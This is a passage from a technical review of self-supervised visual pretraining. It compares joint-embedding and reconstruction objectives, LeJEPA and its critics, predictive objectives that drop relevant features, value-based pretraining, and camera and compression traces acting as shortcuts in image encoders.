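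Van Assel and colleagues conclude that joint embedding is the safer choice for real data, because irrelevant features such as backgrounds are often strong and their strength is hard to know in advance. This advice holds only if the augmentations change the irrelevant features at least moderately. An irrelevant feature that the augmentations leave unchanged gets the highest possible score, 1, as a fixed watermark does in Fisher contrastive learning. Joint embedding then keeps that feature, however faint, in preference to any content that the augmentations change. The random bits that Chen, Luo and Li added to their images were such a feature, and so is a faint camera trace that survives cropping and colour changes. A reconstruction model would drop the camera trace because it contributes so little to the pixel values.

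In the argument for joint embedding, "unpredictable detail" means detail that differs between views. But a shortcut is often highly predictable from one view to another.

The model also leaves out some difficulties that earlier experiments raised. It places content and nuisance in separate directions and makes them independent, whereas fish and people in ImageNet are correlated. Real encoders have many more outputs than the model's encoder, so they may record a nuisance without losing content.

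### Tests on corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues first checked the theorems on images of handwritten digits, reducing each image to 50 dimensions and adding 50 more of artificial noise. Reconstruction found the content regardless of alignment when the noise was weak, but failed when it was strong, even with more samples and considerable alignment. Joint embedding needed some alignment in both cases but worked well under stronger noise. They got similar results on pictures of clothing, Japanese characters and measurements of gene activity in single cells.

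For deep networks, the researchers trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) and two non-contrastive joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Before training, they damaged the photographs with pixelation, random noise or blur. Each photograph kept the same damage throughout, so the damage was part of the data and not an augmentation. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent, with arrows from the mildest damage to the most severe. The last column gives the average fall as a percentage of the accuracy under mild damage.

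| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4 |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5 |
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1 |

MAE lost about twice as much accuracy as the other two, as the theory predicts for a strong nuisance, but the objective may not be the only reason. Each method used its own standard augmentations, and BYOL's normally include a Gaussian blur, which resembles one of the three kinds of damage. Linear probes also disadvantage MAE, since reconstruction models usually need fine-tuning to perform best. The experiment measures how much content survives. It does not test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut like the copyright tag, because the damage did not reveal what the photograph showed.

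In a second set of tests, Van Assel and colleagues varied the alignment directly. They applied 16 kinds of damage at five strengths to the small CIFAR-10 photographs, then added more damage of the same kind as an augmentation. This raised SimCLR's accuracy in 67.5 per cent of the 80 combinations. With fairly heavy fog in the data, for instance, random extra fog raised accuracy from 49.0 to 67.1 per cent. The amount of extra fog did not have to match the fog in the data closely. For brightness changes and spatter, SimCLR did best without any extra damage. In some cases, damage to the data halved SimCLR's accuracy, from about 80 to about 40 per cent. A supervised network with the same augmentations was much less sensitive to most of the damage.

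The remedy works because the developer knows that the nuisance is fog. Developers can't align an augmentation with an artefact they don't know is in the data.

### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, November 2025) prevents collapse with a single penalty instead of the usual stop-gradients and moving averages. Balestriero also worked on the comparison by Van Assel and colleagues.

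LeJEPA typically takes two large crops and six small ones from each photograph. The first part of its loss pulls the representations of all eight crops towards the average representation of the two large ones. The second part, called SIGReg, pushes the distribution of representations across photographs towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction and no correlation between outputs.

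Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg tests its projections onto random lines:

$$\text{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} N\int \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,it\,a_m^\top f(x_n)} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt$$

Here $N$ is the batch size, $f(x_n)$ is the representation of image $n$, and $a_1$ to $a_M$ are random directions. The inner average is the empirical characteristic function, which describes how the projected points are distributed, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is its value for a standard Gaussian. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. If the projections are standard Gaussian in every direction, the representations must follow an isotropic Gaussian. Training draws new directions at every step, so a few hundred at a time can cover the space. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the prediction term plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, and Balestriero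 and LeCun recommend starting with $\lambda = 0.05$.

Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because nobody knows the later tasks in advance. Linear probes often include a penalty on large weights, which shrinks predictions based on a feature of variance $s$ by the factor $s/(s+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\rho = 0.1$ and an encoder's two features have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, a probe recovers 95 per cent of a quantity that depends on the first feature but only 67 per cent of one that depends on the second. With an even encoder, which gives the same two features a variance of 1 each, the probe recovers 91 per cent of either quantity. Balestriero and LeCun prove that any uneven encoder has a higher bias than the even one on some task.

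A second lemma shows that the estimated weights of a probe without a penalty vary less from one training set to another when the variances are equal. However, more variable weights do not by themselves mean worse predictions, because least squares without a penalty makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the features.

Equal variances do not yet make the distribution Gaussian. That part of the argument comes from classifiers that average the labels of nearby examples. If more neighbours lie on one side of a new example than on the other, the average leans to that side. For neighbours within a radius $r$, the squared bias averaged over all examples is approximately

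$$\frac{r^4}{(K+2)^2}\,\tau^2 J(p)$$

where $K$ is the number of outputs, $\tau^2$ reflects how steeply the target varies, and $J(p)$ measures how sharply the density $p$ of the representations changes from place to place. Among all distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the smallest $J(p)$.

This analysis concerns the risk of error over unknown tasks, which Balestriero and LeCun describe as an expected risk in some passages and a worst-case risk in others. The analysis does not establish which features an encoder should record. The linear comparison explicitly assumes that the two encoders capture the same features and differ only in how they spread them out.

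As with InfoNCE, an encoder can therefore minimise the loss by recording an artefact. If every photograph has a watermark containing a unique random number that no augmentation alters, an encoder could map each number to a random point from an isotropic Gaussian and ignore the rest of the photograph. When Balestriero and LeCun say that LeJEPA eliminates "shortcut solutions", they mean collapse.

LeJEPA performs well in practice. A linear probe on a vision transformer trained with it on ImageNet reached 79 per cent accuracy. LeJEPA's training loss also tracked linear-probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, or nearly 0.99 after an adjustment for $\lambda$. This is a practical advantage over the InfoNCE loss, which was lower for the Trifeature encoders that represented shape worse. But probe accuracy was measured on each dataset's own labels, so a shortcut that works throughout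 a dataset would raise it too.

### The reply that features should not be isotropic

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, November 2026) argued that SIGReg fails to enforce its target and that the target is too strict anyway.

They searched for batches of 256 points that lay in only some of 64 dimensions but still had a low SIGReg value. The test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90 per cent of those confined to 32. They traced this to sampling noise. If a Gaussian cloud fills only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance of its projections differs between random lines, and these differences have a variance of $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, or 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. In a batch of $N$ points from a perfect Gaussian, chance alone produces a variance of about $2/N$, or 0.008 for 256 points, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Projecting onto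 more lines does not help because neither variance depends on the number of lines. A batch of 1,024 lowers the chance variance to 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the 48-dimensional batches at that size.

These batches are a worst case, since Das and Chaudhari optimised them to pass the test. But they also measured real LeJEPA encoders and found that the effective number of dimensions was much smaller than the number of outputs throughout training.

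Their objection to the target itself starts from the prediction term, which is proportional to $\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$ if all views of image $i$ have representations of length $\rho_i$. Here $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views disagree. If one image has a disagreement of 1, another has 4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2, then giving the longer representation to the first image makes the sum 4 + 4 = 8, while giving it to the second makes it 1 + 16 = 17. Training therefore gives shorter representations to ambiguous images, such as those in which the object is small or partly hidden. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. But the representations of ambiguous images tend to lie in particular directions, between the centres of two classes, so length depends on direction and the two parts of the LeJEPA loss conflict.

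Das and Chaudhari add that the isotropic Gaussian is optimal only in the worst case over all tasks. Natural tasks have structure, and an encoder may do better on them by giving some features more weight.

Their alternative, PolarReg, matches the lengths of the representations to those of Gaussian vectors, and the angles between them to those of random directions. It does not require length and direction to be independent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy was 78.9 per cent with SIGReg, 80.0 with a simple form of the new penalty that still enforced independence, and 81.0 when that requirement was removed. The finished version of PolarReg reached 82.4. With a large vision transformer on the full ImageNet, PolarReg reached 77.2 per cent after 100 passes through the data, compared with 75.6 for LeJEPA, and 78.8 after 400. iBOT, an older method that uses the usual techniques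 to prevent collapse, reached 79.8 with a smaller network.

The two targets differ less than the title suggests. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions each follow the prescribed distribution, the average square of the representations along any direction is within $2/\sqrt{d}$ of 1, where $d$ is the number of outputs. For 256 outputs, that is between 0.875 and 1.125. An encoder that fully met PolarReg's target would therefore have nearly the equal variances that the linear part of LeJEPA's argument requires, and would mainly lack the Gaussian shape.

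*UR-JEPA* (2026) also argues against the equal variances. SIGReg pushes representations to fill every output dimension even when the data vary in far fewer ways, so *UR-JEPA* proposes a target with a chosen, smaller number of dimensions. Neither alternative favours content over artefacts. The watermark encoder above would also satisfy PolarReg, which still allows length and direction to be independent.

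### Depth, livers and cells

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent case for reconstruction in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. They argue that pixels contain information at every level, from texture to the identity of objects, and that choosing augmentations builds human opinions about what matters into the model. In their view, the original masked autoencoder did poorly because of its design. Its best features were around the 20th of the encoder's 32 layers, which suggested to them that the later layers were helping a weak decoder fill in pixels. It could also fill in many missing patches by copying from their neighbours, a shortcut inherent to reconstruction.

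Their model, Pixio, has a deeper decoder and hides larger blocks, and they trained it on two billion web images. To compare it with DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding model, they froze both encoders and trained a small network to estimate the distance to each point in an indoor photograph. Pixio's typical error was 0.268 metres and DINOv3's was 0.320, although Pixio is smaller. With only a linear layer on top, the errors were 0.366 and 0.559. Pixio was also better at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions. DINOv3 was slightly ahead on some other tests, including estimating depth in driving scenes without training on them.

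This fits the linear model if fine spatial detail is content for a depth task and augmentations such as cropping disturb it. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the two models learned from different images. Yang and colleagues also influenced which features their model learned by adjusting the data. They found that product photographs and text-heavy images dominated their web data, so they sampled fewer of both. They left out image classification, arguing that image-text models now handle it better, so their results provide little evidence about the tasks on which joint embedding usually does best.

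*Pretext Matters* (Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison on medical images, training MAE, DINOv3 and I-JEPA on the same data with networks of the same size. One set of encoders was trained on 4.7 million ultrasound frames and another on about 5 million patches of tissue slides. The encoders were then frozen, and classifiers were trained for 13 diagnostic and anatomical tasks. The table shows AUROC in per cent for some of these tasks. Random guessing would score 50.

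| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty liver (ultrasound) | 65.9 | 86.7 | 98.7 |
| Thyroid tumour (ultrasound) | 69.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Ovarian tumour (ultrasound) | 78.4 | 84.6 | 82.6 |
| Lung cancer type (tissue, first dataset) | 77.1 | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Ovarian cancer type (tissue) | 73.5 | 92.0 | 55.2 |
| Prostate cancer grade (tissue) | 81.9 | 87.0 | 64.0 |

Ivezić and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the features that each task depends on. Fat changes the texture of the whole liver, which suits I-JEPA because it has to learn how large regions continue in order to predict hidden blocks. Pathologists identify cancer from small details such as the shape of cell nuclei, which suits DINOv3 because it learns to match small crops with large ones. Similarity maps supported this explanation for the liver, where I-JEPA grouped patches of the organ together more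 consistently than DINOv3. Two pathologists who did not know which model had produced which pictures both found DINOv3's the easiest to interpret.

The results do not support a simple ranking of the two families. MAE was last on all eight ultrasound tasks, which is consistent with the theory about noisy images. But it beat I-JEPA on four of five tissue tasks, even though I-JEPA predicts representations and should have been better at ignoring differences in staining. I-JEPA and DINOv3 are both joint-embedding methods, yet the gap between them was often larger than the gap between either of them and MAE.

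The methods used different augmentations and training recipes, and DINOv3 also predicts masked patches, so signal location is a plausible but unproven explanation. I-JEPA's near-chance results on tissue might be partly due to settings tuned for photographs. High accuracy also doesn't show which features a model used. For example, one thyroid image in the study has measurement marks around the nodule, which a classifier could learn to use.

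Ivezić and colleagues advise developers to work out where the diagnostic signal lies before choosing an objective. This is difficult for a foundation model because one encoder has to serve tasks whose signals lie in different places. In ultrasound alone, I-JEPA was 12 points better at detecting fatty liver, while DINOv3 was better for tumours of the ovary, breast and gallbladder.

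## The case for adding a signal about what matters

A developer has to know where the diagnostic signal lies to follow the advice of Ivezić and colleagues, but unlabelled scans do not contain that information. Some researchers conclude that pretraining itself must include a signal about what matters. Their main reason is that an objective computed only from the data can measure predictability but not relevance.

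Suppose a hospital wants an encoder that records the lungs in chest X-rays and ignores the writing on them, while an archivist wants one that records the writing. If both train on the same scans with the same objective, computed from the scans alone, they get the same encoder. If that encoder has room for only one of the two features, one user gets the wrong feature. *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) similarly concludes, from experiments with augmentations, that how good a representation is depends on the downstream task. The argument is weaker when the encoder has room for both features, because each user can then pick out the right one with a few labels.

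On the other side, *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (2020) proves that if two views share nearly all the information about a task, self-supervised training can extract almost as much of it as supervised training. But choosing views that meet this condition takes some knowledge of the task, and the representation can also keep whatever else the views share. The condition fails completely when a feature matters but one view carries no information about its value in the other.

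### A visible feature that latent prediction drops

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, isolated this case in a small simulated world. At each step an agent receives a 12-by-12-pixel grey image, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the action. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner encodes one bit. The rest of the image is a wave pattern whose motion is completely predictable. In the hardest case the bit is a fresh coin flip at every step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if its action matches the current bit.

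The experiment has a two-by-two design that varies whether the agent's actions control the bit and whether the bit determines the reward or has no effect on it. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives and tested whether a linear probe could read the bit. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows five of the six objectives. "Latent prediction" is joint-embedding prediction of the next image's representation.

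| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction plus a controllability term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction plus reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

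Latent prediction did not retain the coin flip, although the patch was clearly visible. The encoder had not collapsed, since its outputs still varied in about 40 independent directions, but it recorded the background and left out the patch. Widening the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. In another simulated world, latent prediction recovered the bit perfectly when the bit never changed, but its accuracy was only 0.61 when the bit was a coin flip. The bit determined the reward in both cases, so the difference came from the bit's predictability.

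Training the encoder on the reward as well brought the accuracy to 1.00, even when only 5 per cent of the 20,000 training steps had rewards. With 2 per cent, accuracy was 0.77, just above the 0.75 that Pendharkar counts as keeping the feature.

Reconstruction also kept the bit, and it used no labels, so the experiment does not show that every objective without an outside signal fails. Keeping the bit was fairly easy because the patch covers 6 per cent of the image. In Van Assel and colleagues' linear model, reconstruction would drop a feature that changed the pixels much less.

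Unpredictability does not explain every result in the table either. When the agent controls the bit, the current bit and the action together determine the next one, but latent prediction still dropped the bit even when given the action. The moving background may have dominated training, as colour does in SimCLR. Pendharkar's worlds are tiny and synthetic, and the paper makes no claim about how often large pretrained models lose features this way.

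### Signals that the data already contains

The sixth objective was inverse dynamics, in which the network infers the agent's action from two successive images. The probe's accuracy on the uncontrollable, relevant bit was 0.52 when the agent acted at random and 1.00 when it usually took the correct action. The agent's choices revealed the bit without anyone labelling it, which Pendharkar counts as supervision by actions. Captions help image-text models in a similar way, because they record what people thought worth mentioning.

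Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, worked out when such data is enough. They proved that predicting the next representation from the current one and the action keeps everything an agent needs, for any reward that depends only on the state of the world. Pendharkar's reward is not covered, because it depends on whether the action matched the bit, which the reward label shows but the next image does not. If the score appeared on the screen, predicting the next image would require knowing the bit.

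Rakelly and colleagues also proved that the guarantee fails for inverse dynamics and for prediction that ignores the action. They tested this in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. The encoder trained by inverse dynamics recorded the fruit's position poorly, because the player does not control the fruit. A self-driving car could miss the colour of a traffic light for the same reason. Adding the immediate reward to inverse dynamics does not always help, because two situations can have the same reward now but require different actions to earn a reward later.

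Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested a small signal in a harder setting. Developers would like to train robots on web videos, which show behaviour but do not record the actions behind it. One method infers a "latent action", a compact description of what changed between two frames, then uses a few labelled examples to translate it into real actions. The method performed poorly when the researchers added moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes to four simulated movement tasks. Using the same labels during pretraining, where they covered about 2.5 per cent of the data, raised performance 4.2-fold on average. The resulting agents still reached less than half the performance of agents trained with every action labelled.

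### Liu's impossibility theorem

Latent prediction can also keep irrelevant information because it is predictable. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained encoders on videos of a moving dot. The encoders located the dot well when the background noise changed in every frame, but failed when the noise stayed fixed. For contrastive methods, *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) offers a remedy that doesn't need rewards. The remedy is to take the negatives from the same recording, so that a fixed background no longer helps to identify the positive example. A developer still has to know that the slow feature is irrelevant, because the same choice of negatives would also suppress a slow feature that mattered.

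Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, claims that errors of this kind are unavoidable. The model has two variables, a system $s$ that the user cares about and an environment $e$ that influences it:

$$s_{t+1} = a_s s_t + c\,e_t + \text{noise}, \qquad e_{t+1} = a_e e_t + \text{noise}$$

The encoder outputs one number, $y = w_s s + w_e e$, with $w_s^2 + w_e^2 = 1$. The loss is the squared error of the best linear prediction of the next $y$ from the current one. Liu's theorem is that for some stable systems, every encoder with the lowest loss gives more weight to the environment, $e$, than to the system, $s$. Liu argues that more capacity cannot help, because a larger class of encoders can only lower the loss further.

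Liu proves the theorem with an example in which $a_s = 0.05$, $c = -0.90$, $a_e = 0.98$ and the noise variances are 0.05 and 0.10. The example is easier to check if the loss is written as

$$R = V(1 - \rho^2)$$

where $V$ is the variance of $y$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between its successive values. An encoder can lower this loss by making $y$ more predictable or by making it smaller.

| Encoder | $w_s$ | $w_e$ | $V$ | $\rho$ | Loss |
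|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.96 | 0.174 |
| Environment only | 0 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.98 | 0.100 |
| Lowest loss | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.074 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| Most predictable | −0.48 | 0.88 | 4.44 | 0.99 | 0.117 |

The encoder with the lowest loss lies at 43.7 degrees from the system axis, so it gives slightly more weight to the system than to the environment. The example therefore contradicts the theorem it is meant to prove. In the formal version in the supplement, Liu claims only that the best encoder differs from the system-only encoder, which the example does support.

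The best encoder's current output also explains only about 0.2 per cent of the variance of its next output. The loss is low because the output barely varies. The system and the environment have a correlation of −0.97, so adding them in nearly equal parts cancels out almost all their variation. Joint-embedding methods include anti-collapse terms to rule out this kind of solution. LeJEPA, for instance, pushes every output towards a variance of 1.

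The loss has the same fault when the variables are uncoupled. The environment is then highly predictable ($\rho = 0.98$) and the system almost unpredictable ($\rho = 0.05$), yet the system has the lower loss, 0.05 against 0.10, because its noise is smaller. Liu's summary, that the loss favours whatever is slower or less noisy, is wrong about slowness here.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that a predictive objective does not inherently favour the user's variable and can favour another that is easier to predict. If the variance of the output is held fixed, the best encoder is the one with the most predictable output, and it leans towards the environment, by 0.88 to 0.48. But the encoder in this example has only one output for two variables, and an encoder with two outputs could record both. Even if an encoder recorded only the environment, a linear readout could recover 94 per cent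 of the system's variance, because the two variables are so closely correlated.

The experiments add little. Liu trained 2,695 small networks and measured what share of each encoder's sensitivity belonged to the system. The share averaged 0.49, close to the 0.5 that untrained networks would average by symmetry. In a test with up to 100 environment variables, the best linear encoder did not use the system at all, but its advantage again came from low noise, since every environment variable by itself has a loss of 0.10 however slowly it changes.

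Liu also trained recurrent networks on a nonlinear system. Of those that predicted both variables, 55 per cent tracked the environment more closely than the system, compared with 24 per cent of those that predicted only the system. Most of these networks did so by a tiny margin. When Liu required the correlation with the environment to be 5 per cent stronger than the correlation with the system, only 1 of 51 and 0 of 49 networks, respectively, met the threshold.

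Liu puts more weight on the errors after a change in the environment that included doubling its noise. They rose 1.82-fold for networks that predicted both variables and not at all for those that predicted only the system. But noisier variables are harder for any model to predict. With Liu's noise levels of 0.3 for the system and 0.2 for the environment, a perfect predictor's error on both variables would rise by a factor of (0.3² + 0.4²)/(0.3² + 0.2²) = 1.92, while its error on the system alone would not rise. The result is therefore not evidence that the networks learned fragile representations.

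Liu asserts that the theorem extends to masked autoencoders, contrastive learning and joint-embedding prediction, because none of them separates system from environment. Liu does not prove this, and these methods' losses treat variance differently from the loss in the example.

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, prove that common predictive objectives recover a signal that changes partly at random and distinguish it from nuisance. Their assumptions include an encoder with enough outputs and training that reaches the ideal optimum. The result is compatible with Liu's, although it sounds like the reverse, because Mikulasch and Zenke define nuisance by predictability. Nuisance is whatever affects a single observation and, once the signal is known, has no link to the context used for prediction. By that definition,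 Pendharkar's coin flip is nuisance and a slowly changing environment is signal.

One of their experiments shows how much the results depend on which observations a developer pairs. They ran it twice on the same computer-generated images, each time linking different features across the two images of a pair. The table shows how much of the variation in two features a linear readout recovered with one version of the loss, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

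| Feature | Object features linked | Lighting and background linked |
|---|---|---|
| One angle of the object's rotation | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Colour of the spotlight | −0.01 | 0.94 |

Both runs used the same loss and the same images. Only the pairing indicated to the encoder whether the object or the lighting was content.

### Value-based pretraining

Outside signals already influence most pretraining, but slowly. *Pre-training isn't bitter enough* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) points out that developers train a model, test it on downstream tasks, adjust the data or augmentations, and start again. *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) describes an alternative that uses a small set of examples with checkable answers during pretraining.

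The method has two parts, a learner and a designer. The learner is the foundation model, which trains only on unlabelled data. The designer is a small network that turns each unlabelled batch into a prediction task, for example by choosing which parts of an image to hide. The labelled examples train the designer and never update the learner directly.

To judge a task, the method compares two gradients, which describe how a loss changes as the learner's parameters change. The gradient $g_{\text{pre}}$ comes from the self-supervised loss on the designer's task, and $g_{\text{down}}$ comes from the loss on the labelled examples. If the learner takes a small step of size $\eta$ on the designer's task, the downstream loss falls by approximately

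$$\eta\,(g_{\text{pre}} \cdot g_{\text{down}})$$

The dot product in brackets is the value of the task. Suppose the learner has two parameters and $g_{\text{down}} = (2, 1)$. A task with $g_{\text{pre}} = (1, 1)$ has a value of 3, so a step of size 0.01 should lower the downstream loss by about 0.03. A task with $g_{\text{pre}} = (1, -3)$ has a value of −1, so the same step should raise the loss by about 0.01. Training adjusts the designer to produce tasks with higher values, and the learner then takes an ordinary self-supervised step. The approximation covers only one step. Ke and Fanti prove a lower bound on the improvement from that step, but they do not prove that a whole training run will end with a better model.

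For language models, the designer changes the target for the next token. The target normally gives the true token a probability of 1, but the designer can move a limited part of that to other tokens to which the learner already assigns high probability. Ke and Fanti continued the pretraining of Qwen1.5 models on worked mathematics solutions, using 1,024 grade-school problems from GSM8K as feedback. Ordinary and value-based training ran for the same amount of time. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new GSM8K problems and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that was not used for feedback. The ± values are standard deviations across runs.

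| Model size (parameters) | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, value-based | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, value-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.2 ± 1.2 | 22.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 4 billion | 56.5 ± 1.6 | 59.0 ± 1.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.3 ± 1.1 | 66.2 ± 0.6 | 58.8 | 58.7 |

The gain on GSM8K shrinks as the models grow, and at 7 billion parameters it is smaller than the variation between ordinary training runs. Ke and Fanti also report a larger gain for a Qwen2.5 model, from 22.2 to 29.6 per cent, but it is based on a single run, and the test named in their text differs from the one in their results table.

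For images, the designer used feedback from labelled examples of outlining objects and estimating depth to alter the views used to train DINOv3. With the larger of two networks, the typical depth error fell from 0.575 to 0.552, and the standard score for outlining objects rose from 51.3 to 52.5. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, which was not used for feedback, rose from 84.1 to 84.6 per cent.

Two controls help explain the language gains. With random vectors in place of the downstream gradient, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.3 per cent on GSM8K, below ordinary training, so the content of the feedback matters. But training on the model's own predictions without feedback produced almost half of the gain, with a score of 57.6 per cent.

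### Narrower models and new shortcuts

One objection is that a signal about some tasks will make a general model worse at others. This happened in a simple case in Pendharkar's table, where the encoder trained with the reward kept only the bits that affected the reward, so a later user could not recover any of the others. Value-based pretraining lowered the smallest Qwen model's MMLU score by 3 points but barely changed the larger models' scores. DINOv3 improved on five of six image-retrieval tests that were not used for feedback. Ke and Fanti's method can also add up the gradients of several tasks. In a single run with combined feedback, GSM8K rose from 44.3 to 45.3 per cent and MMLU from 41.9 to 42.2.

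*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides stronger evidence on narrowing. The project left the training objective unchanged but ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained language models on the top tenth. Selecting data for a single benchmark produced specialized models. A model trained on data selected for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, scored 27.0 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, while a model trained on data selected for MMLU scored 53.0.

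Broader targets did much better. Larger training runs compared two sets of targets with a strong general-purpose filter. The table gives average scores.

| Data selected for | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| General quality | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting for the ten benchmarks therefore lowered scores elsewhere by about two points, while selecting for the 39 did not lower them compared with the general filter. In smaller runs, scores on benchmarks outside the target set began to rise only once the set exceeded about five benchmarks. The paper also argues that "every data selection method inherently has a target", since researchers refine their filters by checking benchmark scores. If so, researchers who leave out an explicit signal are still relying on an unstated one.

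The other worry is that labels can introduce their own shortcuts. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, pretrained encoders on images from Shah and colleagues that join a digit to a photograph, either of which is enough to predict the label. They then froze each encoder and trained a new linear classifier on images with randomly paired halves. The classifier identified the photograph correctly 51.5 per cent of the time with a supervised encoder, 86.1 per cent with self-supervised encoders and 79.9 per cent with autoencoders. Once the supervised encoder could predict the label from the digit, encoding the photograph as well did little to reduce its training loss.

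This argument applies more to replacing the self-supervised objective with labels than to adding a few labels to it. Ke and Fanti stress that their learner never trains on the labelled examples. When they removed near-duplicates of the test problems from the training text, value-based training still scored higher, at 57.5 against 56.7 per cent, but its lead fell from 2.5 points to 0.8, which is within the variation between runs. Overlap with the test problems may therefore account for much of the original gain.

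A shortcut in the labelled examples can still influence the learner, even if the learner never sees the labels, because $g_{\text{down}}$ is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would follow. If almost every COVID-positive scan in the feedback set came from one hospital, recording that hospital's markings would lower the downstream loss, and the designer would learn to favour tasks that make the markings prominent. Ke and Fanti's controls do not include a feedback set with such an artefact.

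## The case for changing the data and the augmentations

A network can learn a shortcut only if its training data contains one. Some researchers therefore want to keep the loss and change the data or the augmentations until the shortcut no longer helps.

In a simple case the argument is exact. Let *c* be the content of an image, *t* a trace such as its compression setting, and *y* its label or caption. If *t* is independent of both *c* and *y*, then for any feature *h* of the content

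$$p(y \mid h(c), t) = p(y \mid h(c))$$

The trace cannot improve the prediction, no matter how little of the content the network has learned. When a network matches two views, there is no *y*, and the trace helps because both views share it. If the augmentation gives each view its own random value of *t*, the trace no longer helps the network match them. Both methods make the shortcut useless without changing the loss function.

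### Traces of cameras and compression

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 released encoders for traces that people can barely see. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail. The researchers saved ImageNet photographs with six JPEG settings and trained a linear probe to predict the setting. The best image-text encoders exceeded 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

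They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a smartphone and with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. One encoder that was almost always right fell below 85 per cent when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. But the 47 encoders differ in loss, data and augmentations at once, so we can't tell the cause from the ranking.

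Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause by training their own encoders. They use three measures:

- Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear probe that names the trace.
- Semantic prediction is the accuracy of a classifier that names the object by looking up the most similar labelled photographs.
- Distraction measures how much the trace interferes with that lookup. In one test, labelled photographs of the correct class share the test photograph's compression setting and all others have a different one. In a second test the settings are the other way round. Distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two tests, and an encoder that ignored compression would score 0.

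They hypothesize that compression and camera settings act as shortcuts because they correlate with the subject of a photograph. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They measure such correlations with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two categories are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. If 60 per cent of dog photographs but only 40 per cent of cat photographs used the first of two JPEG settings, V would be 0.2. For JPEG settings and classes, V is 0.047 in the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, though the two collections also differ in size and content.

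A controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues gives better evidence. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class, then saved each photograph with its class's setting with probability *p* and with a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to *p*. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of seven versions of the data, from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1. At *p* = 0 the probe could barely predict the JPEG setting. As *p* rose, metadata prediction and distraction both rose, and at high values the network became worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. But its accuracy went up on test photographs with the same planted correlation, so an ordinary random split would have made the most damaged network look like the best one.

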